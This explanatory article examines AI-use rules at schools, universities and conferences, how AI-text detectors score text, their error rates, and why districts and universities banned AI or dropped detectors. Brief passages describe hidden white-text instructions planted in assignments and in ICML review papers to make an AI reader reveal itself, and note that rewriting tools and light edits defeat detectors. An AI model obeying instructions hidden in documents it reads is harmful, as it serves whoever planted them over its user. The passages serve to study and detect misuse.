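# What happens to AI use rules that depend on unreliable detection

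## How do AI use rules come to depend on detection?

An AI use rule forbids, limits or requires disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence (AI) for a task. Schools, universities and scientific conferences have written many such rules since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next word, and can therefore write essays, reports and reviews. AI use rules concern how someone made a piece of work, which the work itself may not show, so enforcement often rests on detection, which means finding out afterwards whether someone used AI.

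*Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary class of fifty students who must each write a scientific report without AI. Suppose the students work at home, and one spends three evenings on the report while another gets one from a chatbot within a minute. Both reports contain a method, some results and a discussion in correct English, and the marker watched neither student work. Bassett and colleagues think the marker could not know that one of them broke the rule, and that nobody can enforce a ban on AI unless someone supervises the work. Many institutions have tried anyway, and how much detection they need depends on the kind of rule they wrote.

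### Four kinds of rule

An access ban blocks AI tools on devices or networks. A school that blocks a chatbot's website only needs to monitor traffic on its own network, and teachers don't have to judge whether a finished essay was written with AI. But the block doesn't cover a phone on a mobile connection or a laptop at home, because they are outside the school's network.

A flat prohibition forbids AI for the task wherever the work happens. One American master's programme in public policy has had such a rule for its application essays since 2023. Applicants sign a statement that they did not use generative AI, and the admissions office did not run the essays through detection software. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, later ran the essays through such software, which labelled at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of the 2025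 applicants. To enforce such a rule, somebody must establish whether AI was used at any stage, and the stages themselves are hard to define. Bassett and colleagues ask whether an assessment begins when a student receives the task, in which case brainstorming with a chatbot breaks the rule, or only when the student starts writing the text to be handed in.

Many institutions allow some uses of AI and forbid others. In 2026, the position paper track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes, and required people to write the substance of each paper. The track's chairs sorted a dozen uses by whether they broke the rule (NeurIPS, 2026). Proofreading was clearly allowed, and having a model write a passage from a one-sentence plan was clearly forbidden. Heavy line editing, reorganising paragraphs and translation fell in between.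 To enforce such a rule, someone has to detect AI use and also work out what the AI did, and how much of it, from a text in which human and machine wording may be thoroughly mixed.

Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, arrange student essays on a scale of eight levels. At the first level, the student writes everything. Next come essays in which a model makes small corrections, and then essays that a model rewrites while keeping the student's content. At the following levels, the model writes from a summary of the student's points, from the summary plus the assignment, or from the assignment alone. At the far end, other software rewrites the AI's essay, in some cases specifically to hide its origin. An institution's rule sets a boundary on this scale between acceptable and unacceptable work. A complete ban on AI puts the boundary right after the first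 level.

Disclosure rules permit AI use but require people to report it. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, adopted one for 2026, under which authors and reviewers must say when they use an LLM and remain responsible for what it produces. Detection is unnecessary when authors comply, but ICLR also said it would reject papers for extensive undisclosed LLM use. To do that, its organisers have to identify extensive use in papers whose authors reported none, which puts them in much the same position as the marker with fifty reports.

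### Ways of observing

Supervision is the most direct method. In an invigilated exam or an oral, a person watches the work happen, so no one needs to infer from the result how it was done. Supervision takes staff time and is impractical for some tasks, such as a three-week research report.

Records of the writing process can substitute for watching someone write. A word processor's version history shows a text growing, and a marker can compare early drafts with the final one. When NeurIPS chairs had strong but not decisive suspicions about a paper, they asked its authors for a version from before any AI editing, another from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the submitted text, with an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. Bassett and colleagues distrust this kind of evidence because AI agents can now draft and revise a document over time, leaving a history that looks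 like a person's. They also think it unfair to demand drafts from students who did not know they had to keep them.

A planted mark is a signal that someone puts in place beforehand to show later whether AI was used. Some American universities have advised teachers to hide an odd request in the assignment text, in tiny white letters. Faulkner University's example, which Bassett and colleagues quote with disapproval, was a metaphor relating photosynthesis to a baseball result from 1957. A student who copies the whole assignment into a chatbot copies the request too, and the metaphor may turn up in the essay. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, also a machine-learning conference, hid an instruction in each paper they sent out for review. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), 398 reviewers who had agreed to use no LLM used one. A watermark is another kind of planted mark,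 a pattern that the AI company builds into the model's output. Gehring and Paaßen left watermarks out of their tests because editing can weaken them and because the widely used models did not have them.

Readers can also try to judge from the finished text whether AI wrote it, but with limited success. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each for signs of AI. The officers' ratings would have ranked an AI essay above a human one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. (Nobody knew for certain who had written each essay, so the study used detection software to label them.) Some heavy users of chatbots do better, but Jabarian and Imas (2025) note in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that expert readers cannot keep up with the volume of text that institutions might want to check. AI-text detectors, which are programs that estimate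 from a text's wording whether a language model wrote it, can handle that volume. They also work on essays that people have already submitted and require no preparation and no cooperation from the writer, which largely explains why so many institutions adopted them.

### How a detector turns wording into a score

Older detectors rely on predictability. A language model goes through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score an existing text, the software notes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. It then averages the logarithms of these probabilities over all *L* tokens and reverses the sign:

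log-perplexity = −(1/*L*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L)

Undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity. If the model had given every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2; at one in fifty, it would be 50. People tend to choose less predictable words than language models do, so a low perplexity suggests AI writing. *ChatGPT or Human?* (2023) describes the simplest version of this method. It uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to compute the perplexity of texts of known origin, and looks for the cut-off that best separates the human texts from the AI ones. It then labels new texts as human above the cut-off and as AI below it.

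The method fails when people write predictable text, such as the American Declaration of Independence, which language models can predict closely because they were trained on it. Later tools of this kind therefore add a comparison. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) uses two language models and divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how unexpected one model's predictions are under the other. DetectGPT makes small changes to the text and checks whether the original was more probable than the altered copies, as AI text tends to be. GPTZero, a commercial detector, uses perplexity and how much it varies across the text, according to the research group Epoch AI.

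Most newer detectors are trained classifiers. Their developers show a neural network many examples of human and AI writing and let it learn whatever separates them, instead of choosing a property such as predictability in advance. Emi and Spero (2024) describe in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* how their company built one. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier and had language models write counterparts that closely matched the content of some of them. After a first round of training, they ran the network on the remaining human documents, added those it wrongly labelled as AI to the training set along with new AI counterparts, and continued training. They added these examples to focus training on the hard cases, since the network soon learned to sort most examples correctly.

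A trained classifier usually scores a text in pieces. NeurIPS used one called Pangram to check its position papers. According to the chairs, Pangram splits a paper into windows of around 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags those above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a score of 100% means that every window looked at least partly AI-generated, not that AI wrote every word. The chairs rejected papers that scored 90% or more and did not allow the usual appeal. The cut-off was 50% for authors who had declared no AI use or had declared nothing. Turnitin, which sells text-checking software to universities, instead averages the scores of overlapping segments, according to the University of Wisconsin–Superior's *Canvas* guide for instructors.

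Turnitin was known for plagiarism checking long before it sold an AI detector, and the two products can look alike on a teacher's screen, but they give very different evidence. Plagiarism software compares a submission with a store of existing documents and shows the matching passage and its source, so the student and the marker can compare the two texts and argue about whether the overlap matters. An AI detector has no second text to show. Bassett and colleagues stress that outside controlled tests, nothing can conclusively confirm whether a flagged text came from AI. Their objection applies to individual cases, and anyone can still count a detector's mistakes by testing it on many texts of known origin.

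### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Bassett and colleagues imagine 1,000 papers, 100 of them written by AI, and a detector that flags 90% of the AI papers and 1% of the human ones. The detector flags a paper when its score is above the level set for reporting a text as AI-written.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human-written | 9 | 891 | 900 |

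The 9 human papers with a flag are false positives, so the false positive rate is 9 out of 900, or 1%. The 10 AI papers without a flag are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all papers that break the rule, which here is 100 out of 1,000 if the rule forbids AI altogether. The chance that a flag is right depends on all three numbers. Developers can measure the two error rates in a laboratory, but the base rate is specific to each class or conference, and usually nobody there knows it.

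Jabarian and Imas write the two error rates as functions of the threshold. Each text gets a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the detector flags it if *s* is at least τ:

false positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ τ, given a human author)
false negative rate = Pr(*s* < τ, given AI text)

Raising the threshold τ means a detector flags fewer human texts but misses more AI texts. Even a very accurate detector has this trade-off. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram on 1,992 human passages and on matching passages from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. With τ at 0.1, their rates imply that Pangram flagged about 2 human passages and missed about 9 AI passages. With τ at 0.9, it flagged no human passages and missed about 32 AI passages.

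A threshold chosen for one detector and type of text also means little for another. Jabarian and Imas found that the threshold that gave Pangram the widest gap between correct and false flags was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. They suggest that institutions set a policy cap instead of a fixed threshold. The cap is the highest false positive rate they will tolerate, such as 0.5%. The institution then adjusts the threshold until the detector stays under the cap on texts like its own, and measures how much AI writing the detector misses.

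Other detector settings, such as verdict categories and window size, also act as thresholds. GPTZero labels texts "human", "mixed" or "AI written" and gives a confidence level for each verdict. Isley and colleagues counted only high-confidence "AI written" verdicts. When they also counted "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts, the false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold. At NeurIPS, the chairs worried that one AI-written paragraph could make Pangram label a whole 300-word window as AI-written. They tried windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. But the average score on ten papers that ChatGPT had written for the test also fell, from 100% to 91%, and it dropped to 62% with 50-word windows.

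All these counts class each text as either human or AI. Under a rule that allows AI polishing, flagging a student's own essay that a model has tidied up is also a false positive, even if the detector has correctly picked up AI wording. Gehring and Paaßen measured the effect on four detectors, none of them a leading commercial product, allowing each a false positive rate of 5%. The detectors caught between 57% and 91% of the forbidden essays when the rule banned all AI use, but between 22% and 55% when it let a model rewrite the student's own text. Pangram did better in the NeurIPS chairs' own trial, flagging none of the permitted kinds of editing, but that trial used only ten short excerpts.

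## What did schools and universities ban, and what did they reverse?

American school districts were the first large institutions to ban ChatGPT, and they needed no detector because they blocked the website. Los Angeles and New York, the country's two largest districts, did so within weeks of the chatbot's release. Both moved towards looser rules in 2023 but restricted AI again in September 2026. Universities more often made rules about the work students hand in, and from April 2023 many could check that work with an AI-text detector that Turnitin had added to its plagiarism software. A growing number of universities have since switched the detector off.

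The districts lifted a ban that had never depended on judging pupils' work, and the universities generally went on restricting AI after they dropped the detector. These reversals were therefore not simply a case of institutions giving up on AI bans because they could not detect AI use.

### School districts block ChatGPT, then welcome it

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). New York's education department confirmed its own block in January 2023. GovTech reported that the department had imposed it in December at schools' request. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed.

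New York City's education department added ChatGPT to a list of restricted websites that also included Netflix, Roblox and YouTube. A spokesperson cited "negative impacts on student learning" and doubts about whether the chatbot's content was safe and accurate, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. Klein (2023), in *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*, names cheating as the concern. The block was a weak remedy for cheating because, as Chalkbeat pointed out, it covered only the department's own devices and networks. When Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania explained why it would not ban ChatGPT, it noted that pupils could still reach the tool off campus or on their own devices. TeachAI reproduces the district's statement in its guidance for schools.

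New York's block lasted less than six months. David Banks, then chancellor of the city's schools, announced the change on 18 May 2023 in an essay called *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. In the passages Klein quotes, Banks wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for pupils and teachers, and that pupils would work in a world where they needed to understand it. His team had also seen teachers at a middle school in Queens use ChatGPT to plan lessons, debate its ethics and check its answers for accuracy. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After 'Knee-Jerk' Ban* (2023) reported that the schools had lifted the ban. Five days later, Klein was less sure that every restriction had gone, and the department had not answered the question. The district's direction was clear by October, when it announced an AI Policy Lab, which Klein (2023) described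 in *180 Degree Turn*.

Los Angeles took a little longer. Its superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said in August 2023 that the district was looking into a more permissive policy. In March 2024 the district launched Ed, its own AI-assisted learning platform. Under the policy in force until the summer of 2026, pupils aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools once they had taken a course in digital citizenship and read the rules on responsible use.

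### The restrictions of September 2026

New York's second ban began as an attempt to write permissive guidance. In March 2026 the district proposed a traffic-light system that put most pupil use in the yellow category, which left the decision to individual teachers. Parents' groups, teachers and some pupils objected. A coalition formed the previous autumn wanted a two-year moratorium on AI in classrooms, and in June, 29 of the 51 City Council members asked the mayor and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, for an immediate pause, according to a Daily News report carried by ArcaMax. Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark", and the district stopped buying software over the summer.

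On 2 September the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and Samuels announced a one-year moratorium. Los Angeles disclosed its own the same day, at the first meeting of a school board committee on AI. Administrators there had already put it in place without asking the board.

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | From classes for two-year-olds through 8th grade (about age 13), nearly 600,000 children | All pupils, about 378,000 |
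| Period | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |
| Scope | All software with generative AI for pupils to use | Generative AI tools on district devices, or through a district account |
| Main means | Switching off AI features, or withdrawing the software | A web filter on laptops and a comparable tool on tablets |
| Teachers | May plan lessons with AI but not grade with it | May use AI on district devices |

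The New York rule covers about two-thirds of the district's pupils. According to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), older pupils may use a few AI tools under a teacher's direct supervision. Up to 50,000 high school pupils may take part in five pilots, in no more than five classes per school. In one pilot, pupils practise close reading with an English program called Quill for at most 15 minutes a week. Every high school pupil takes two 45-minute lessons a year on what AI is and what its risks are. The rule makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities who need assistive technology, for multilingual pupils and for career programmes such as computer science. The district forbids companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, in every grade.

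Mamdani and Samuels based the moratorium mainly on how children learn. Samuels said that working through hard problems and getting them wrong is part of learning, and that no chatbot can do this for a child. Mamdani had seen no study showing a benefit for elementary and middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by AI companies. The mayor also wanted to keep children's data from technology companies. Los Angeles gave more administrative reasons. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reported that the chief academic officer, Pia Sadaqatmal, called AI an emerging technology and said the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the centre. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive that the restrictions would apply while the district reviewed how pupils use AI and what safeguards they need.

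According to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026), Los Angeles administrators acted in the spirit of a unanimous board vote in June to limit screen time, though that vote did not specifically cover AI. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the AI committee, had thought the previous year's policy was still in force, and another member, Nick Melvoin, was uneasy that such a large step had not come from the board. Neither objected to the restriction itself.

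### How the districts enforce their bans

New York relies mostly on controlling the software its schools use. The district will disable the AI features of more than 38 programs that it previously allowed, Mamdani said (*Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). These include Amira, which teaches reading, and products from the publisher HMH. Schools will lose any program whose AI features cannot be switched off. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that, eight days before term, officials had still not named the 38 programs and had admitted to having little hard data on how much AI the schools were using.

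When a reporter asked whether pupils who used AI would be punished, Mamdani replied that putting the policy into practice would start with principals, superintendents and teachers, and named no penalty. Another reporter asked what tools teachers would get to spot AI writing in homework. Samuels said the district would keep supporting teachers and talking with parents, and did not mention detectors. A teacher who suspects that a pupil used AI to write a homework essay is therefore in about the same position under the moratorium as under the first ban in 2023.

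On the Los Angeles school district's laptops, filtering software called Lightspeed blocks every website and app that it classes as an AI tool. The filter also works on a pupil's own computer while the pupil is signed in to a district account. Pupils who are not signed in can still use AI for schoolwork on a personal device, and the district has no policy on this yet.

Even on school devices, an access ban requires some difficult judgements about which software counts as generative AI. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, says generative AI is now hard to separate from other functions. It produces layouts in presentation software, translates for pupils who are learning English, and sometimes completes the next word in an email. Google puts an AI summary above its search results by default. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact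 with these summaries, but a pupil can get an answer just by seeing the summary.

Districts also depend on suppliers to provide a way to turn AI features off. In July 2026, Education Week (2026) reported that Google's AI Mode, a chatbot in its search engine, had no off setting and had answered every homework question from testers posing as children. In September it reported that Google had added its Gemini chatbot to Google Classroom, which the company says more than 150 million students and teachers use. Schools could not vet the change in the usual way, although Gemini stayed off where districts had already turned it off for pupils (Education Week, 2026). A district as large as New York's can threaten to drop a product that has no off switch, but a small district has much less leverage. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group in New York, argues that such bans are worth trying because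 they may push companies to remove the worst features.

Other critics think the policy will do harm if it works. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, said that children from richer families would learn to use AI at home while poorer children would not. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, quotes him calling New York's move a "knee-jerk reaction", the same phrase Banks had used to disown the first ban.

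### Universities adopt a detector and begin to drop it

Turnitin made its AI-text detector easy to adopt in 2023 by showing the results alongside the plagiarism reports that many universities already received. Some universities refused it from the start, including the University of British Columbia (UBC), which decided in April 2023 not to enable it and confirmed the decision in August. One of UBC's five concerns was that nobody could review the detector's results, according to a Mount Royal University (2026) advisory that collects many such decisions. Other universities used the detector for months or years before dropping it.

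| Date | University | Decision on Turnitin's detector or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | British Columbia, Canada | Never enabled it |
| August 2023 | Vanderbilt, United States | Disabled it |
| January 2024 | Australian National University | Disabled it |
| January 2024 | Western, Canada | Stopped using it |
| September 2025 | Waterloo, Canada | Discontinued it |
| October 2025 | Cape Town, South Africa | Disabled it |
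| End of 2025 | Stellenbosch, South Africa | Discontinued it |
| February 2026 | Washington State, United States | Cancelled it |
| June 2026 | Arcadia, United States | Let the contract lapse |
| July 2026 | Free State, South Africa | Set 1 July as the end date |

The University of California, Berkeley also opted out of AI detection after a pilot. In *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026), Johan Steyn, a South African AI consultant, says that two other University of California campuses and Cornell dropped detectors between 2024 and 2025. In August 2026, Mount Royal's working group on AI told teachers to avoid detectors and said it was going ahead with a recommendation to disable Turnitin's. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) reported in October that US universities were turning away from detectors, at a time when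 chatbots had made large-scale cheating easier than ever.

The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) explains the decision in unusual detail. It cites published tests in which detectors were unreliable, and others in which they were biased against students whose first language is not English. The university's technology staff also ran their own tests and found no clear advantage to using the detector. It rated human-written text as 100% AI-generated more than once. Cost was also a consideration, since Waterloo paid for the feature in US dollars. The university concluded that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, and advised instructors to redesign assignments and teach students about AI.

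The South African universities put more weight on how a wrong flag affects a student. Francois Strydom of the University of the Free State said an accusation has severe psychological, academic and disciplinary consequences, so the university would not hand academic judgement to inaccurate software. Hanelie Adendorff of Stellenbosch called reliance on detectors "an enforcement illusion", meaning the belief that a university controls AI use because it has a tool to detect it. Sukaina Walji of the University of Cape Town said that without the detector, staff and students could talk more honestly about learning and acceptable uses of AI.

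Arcadia University, a private university in Pennsylvania, dropped Turnitin's detector because of contract terms rather than accuracy. In spring 2026 it piloted the detector, held 13 workshops and evaluated the tool's accuracy. It then announced that it would renew the tool for 2026–27 because instructors found the extra information useful, and told them to treat the percentage as a starting point, not as proof. But Turnitin had changed its contract terms. Arcadia said the new agreement would give the company a permanent, irrevocable licence to use students' papers in developing products, including AI products. On its lawyers' advice, the university did not renew, and the service ended in June.

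Several South African universities have kept their detectors. North-West University uses detector reports to decide which work to investigate further, and cites an accuracy above 98% and a false positive rate below 1%. The University of Johannesburg combines AI detection with redesigned teaching, and has staff review and interpret the results. Nelson Mandela University and Vaal University of Technology say they never take disciplinary action based on a detector report alone. All four made these statements in the same month, and to the same reporter, as the three universities that had turned against detection.

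### Ansari's count of 55 policy documents

*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026), a study published in November, gives a broader picture than individual announcements can. Samar Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, collected 55 policy and guidance documents, mostly from universities, and sorted each by its default position on AI and its position on detectors.

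Only 4 of the 55 policies prohibit AI by default. They come from Oxford, Stanford, the University of Toronto Mississauga and one faculty of Imperial College London. Another 24 permit AI within limits, and 14 leave the decision to individual staff or programmes. The remaining 13 expect students to use AI, rely on disclosure or have no clear default.

Thirty-two documents take no position on detectors. Of the other 23, 16 reject detectors, 5 allow a result only as an indicator, 1 relies on preventing AI use through supervision or locked-down computers, and 1 requires detection. The one that requires detection, from United Arab Emirates University, obliges teaching staff to run detectors and to penalise students who reuse AI text without reflection. The university still permits a good deal of AI use, sorting uses into prohibited, assistive and integral.

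The figures describe only this sample of 55 documents, which Ansari chose for variety. Of these, 26 are British, including nine from King's College London. About ten are publishers' or editors' policies, which apply to authors and not to students; without them, the default bans would be 4 out of about 45, or 9% instead of 7%. Three are research publications, including two surveys of British policy that partly overlap with the other documents. A language model proposed the codes, and Ansari checked them without a second person to test whether the categories were consistent.

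The sample may also lean against detectors. Ansari set out to test an opinion piece that favours redesigning assessments over banning or detecting AI, and acknowledges that the search may have over-represented institutions that publish about redesign. Documents that reject detectors make up 70% of those with a position, but 29% of all 55. A university that says nothing about detectors may well be using one.

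Even so, outright bans and unlimited permission are both rare in this sample. A university that permits AI within limits still needs some way to know when a student has exceeded them, but 16 documents reject detection software. Ansari has only one reading of each document, mostly from recent versions, so a university that banned AI in 2023 and later reversed the ban is counted the same as one that never banned it.

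### Did unreliable detection cause the reversals?

Sorting the best-documented cases by what each institution changed, and by the reason it gave, produces a mixed picture.

| Case | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| New York, May 2023 | Rule: lifted the access ban | Value of AI for learning and future work |
| New York, September 2026 | Rule: restricted AI again | Children's learning, privacy, lack of independent evidence of benefit |
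| Los Angeles, September 2026 | Rule: withdrew older pupils' access | Screen-time policy, review of safeguards |
| Western, Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Free State | Tool: dropped the detector | Errors |
| Waterloo | Tool: dropped the detector | Errors, bias, cost |
| Arcadia | Tool: dropped the detector | Contract terms on students' papers |

Detector mistakes could not have undone the first bans in New York and Los Angeles, because both districts enforced them with a filter. It is more plausible that the districts gave up because they knew pupils could use ChatGPT everywhere else. Lower Merion avoided a ban partly for that reason, and Banks's remark that pupils were already living in a world with AI comes close to it. But the difficulty of policing homework did not stop New York and Los Angeles from restricting AI again in September 2026, when pupils could still use it elsewhere and neither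 district announced a way to prevent that.

Politics explains the timing of New York's second ban better than technology does. The city had a new mayor and a new chancellor, and a majority of the council had asked for a pause. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?*, credits parents' organising with forcing the ban. Similar pressure was building elsewhere. Candidates for Chicago's school board were signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), and seven states had passed laws on devices and digital tools in classrooms. In Los Angeles, a parents' campaign had called for a moratorium on AI, but administrators tied their decision to the screen-time vote, and parents who came to demand a ban were surprised to find one in place. It is unclear from the public record how much their campaign influenced the decision. The political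 and official reasons also overlap, since the parents were worried about learning, safety and privacy too.

The evidence from universities supports the claim better. Errors are the most common reason they give for removing a detector, and some of their statements suggest that accuracy was the deciding factor. The University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg said that detectors should never have been used and that it would reconsider if sufficiently accurate ones appeared. (It also said that it had never used them, but Ansari records that it disabled Turnitin's detector in 2023.) Washington State also had a practical reason for concern, as its review board had dismissed a third of its AI cases because a detector result was the only evidence.

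Other universities would have had grounds to leave even if the detector had been perfect. Arcadia is the clearest example, because it had already tested the tool's accuracy and decided to keep it. Dalhousie University says Nova Scotia's privacy law and its own data policy bar staff from submitting student work to any AI detector, however accurate. If Turnitin extends Arcadia's new contract terms to other customers, some of those that leave from mid-2026 onwards may be objecting to the licence and not to the errors, so a removal without a stated reason is weak evidence about accuracy.

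Waterloo gave several reasons for dropping its detector, and there is no way to tell how much each one mattered. Most of the research it cited on unreliability had appeared by 2024, yet it kept the detector until September 2025. Its own tests or the subscription fee may have prompted the decision. A university that wants to save money also has an incentive to stress errors, which are a more respectable public reason than cost. That is speculation about Waterloo, but it is a reason for caution with any official explanation. Universities also read one another's announcements. Mount Royal's advisory cites the positions of nine other universities in support of its own recommendation, so a long list of removals contains fewer independent judgements than it seems to.

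It is harder to establish whether losing detectors then led universities to relax their rules. Waterloo still considers it important to detect prohibited AI use, but says no product can do so effectively. The three South African universities that dropped detectors have kept guidelines on acceptable use. Ansari argues that universities can no longer tell whether a student produced a piece of work, partly because detectors are unreliable. But Ansari also cites a 2026 survey in which 94% of British students said they used AI for assessed work. With use that common, a university may allow AI because a ban would be unpopular, because students will need it in their careers, or because it can't catch students who use it. These pressures arose together, so reading one version of each policy can't separate their effects. Comparing successive versions of a university's rules, along with the date it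 removed its detector, would give better evidence.

Universities have responded differently to detector errors. North-West University reports a false positive rate below 1%, while Waterloo found human-written texts that scored 100%. Both can be true, because a detector that wrongly flags few papers could still give some of them the highest score. North-West accepts this risk as long as a lecturer checks each case. Free State looked at similar software and decided that the risk to students was too high.

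## How often are AI-text detectors wrong?

Error rates depend mostly on the kind of text. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best commercial detectors almost never flagged text people wrote without AI. They were much less reliable on human text that a model had polished and on AI text that someone had altered to avoid detection. Universities still rely heavily on older tests, from when detectors were considerably worse. Nearly all the accuracy research that Mount Royal University cited against Turnitin in August 2026 dates from 2023 and 2024.

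### The tests that shaped university policy

In the best-known early study, from 2023, Weixin Liang and four colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders.

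*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang's thesis, which reprints the study, links the flags to low perplexity, or predictable wording. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had much lower perplexity than the rest. When Liang's team had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays a more native-sounding vocabulary, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary in the American pupils' essays, the detectors flagged more of those essays.

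Ninety-one essays is a small sample, and the explanation applies only to detectors that rely on how predictable the text is, which trained classifiers don't have to do. Still, the study gave universities a reason to think that detectors would wrongly flag international students in particular.

Other tests from the period found that detectors both missed AI text and flagged human writing. Weber-Wulff and colleagues (2023) tested 14 tools, including Turnitin's, and none reached 80% overall accuracy, according to Mount Royal University. Overall accuracy combines both kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often a tool would flag human writing. Walters (2023) measured the two separately and found that the false positive rate on human-written essays ranged from 0% to 31% across 16 detectors, and that Turnitin did better than most.

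Perkins and colleagues (2024) found that seven detectors correctly identified 39.5% of AI texts on average, and that lightly altering the texts lowered this by 17.4 percentage points. Turnitin's rate fell the most, from 50% to 7.9%. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because of low accuracy. According to guidance from McGill University, that tool had a false positive rate of 9%.

Vanderbilt University based its case against Turnitin's detector on the company's own claimed false positive rate of about 1%. Vanderbilt had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the previous year, and it calculated that this rate would mean 750 wrongly flagged papers (Do, 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*). That number is somewhat too high, because the 1% applies only to papers that students wrote without AI.

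### Text that people wrote without AI

Researchers who want to be sure that no chatbot was involved use text from before ChatGPT. Jabarian and Imas did this in 2025 and found that Pangram was the only tool they tested that could meet a 0.5% cap on false positives without losing accuracy. Jabarian said in Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that detection had been "really bad" until then and that the result was a surprise. The two economists declare no financial interest connected with the study, which matters because vendors produce many of the accuracy figures in this field.

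Later tests gave similar results. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published by 2018 in a major American science journal, and it flagged one (*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, 2026). Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues collected 642 abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 of them published between 2013 and 2015 (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026). Saha, Juneja and colleagues used reviews that researchers wrote for conferences in 2017 or earlier (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 2026). The search engine audit *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) includes a check on 200 research abstracts, news articles, Reddit posts and Wikipedia pages. Isley and colleagues checked the admissions essays they had from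 2020 to 2022.

| Test | Human text | Pangram's false positives | GPTZero's false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | 0.02% | Not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0% | 0% |
| Saha and colleagues | Peer reviews | 0% | 1% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts of several kinds | 0% | 0% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays | 0.0–0.1% a year | 0.1–0.3% a year |

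Zero false positives is weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.5% would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of 306 abstracts. The 5,000 abstracts and the thousands of admissions essays give more precise estimates, and for the abstracts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is only 0.11%. Tests on old public text have another weakness, which Saha and colleagues acknowledge. Pangram and GPTZero may have trained on the reviews in the test, which would make them look more accurate than they are. The admissions essays best address this problem, because applicants sent them privately to one university and the detectors are unlikely to have seen them.

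In the admissions data, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays from before ChatGPT. Because each applicant sent about five essays, on average 0.8% of applicants had at least one wrongly flagged. Pangram wrongly flagged at least one essay for 0.3% of applicants. At the same error rate per piece of writing, students who hand in dozens of assignments over a degree are more likely than applicants to be wrongly flagged at least once.

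These rates apply only to the detectors' most confident verdict. If the university had also acted on Pangram's "mixed" label, it would have wrongly suspected between 6.3% and 11.9% of applicants, depending on the year.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company. For manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four of the simplest detectors, which measure how well a language model predicts the text, each flagged at least 99.8% of these. RADAR, a detector trained on examples, flagged 88.3%, and Binoculars flagged almost none.

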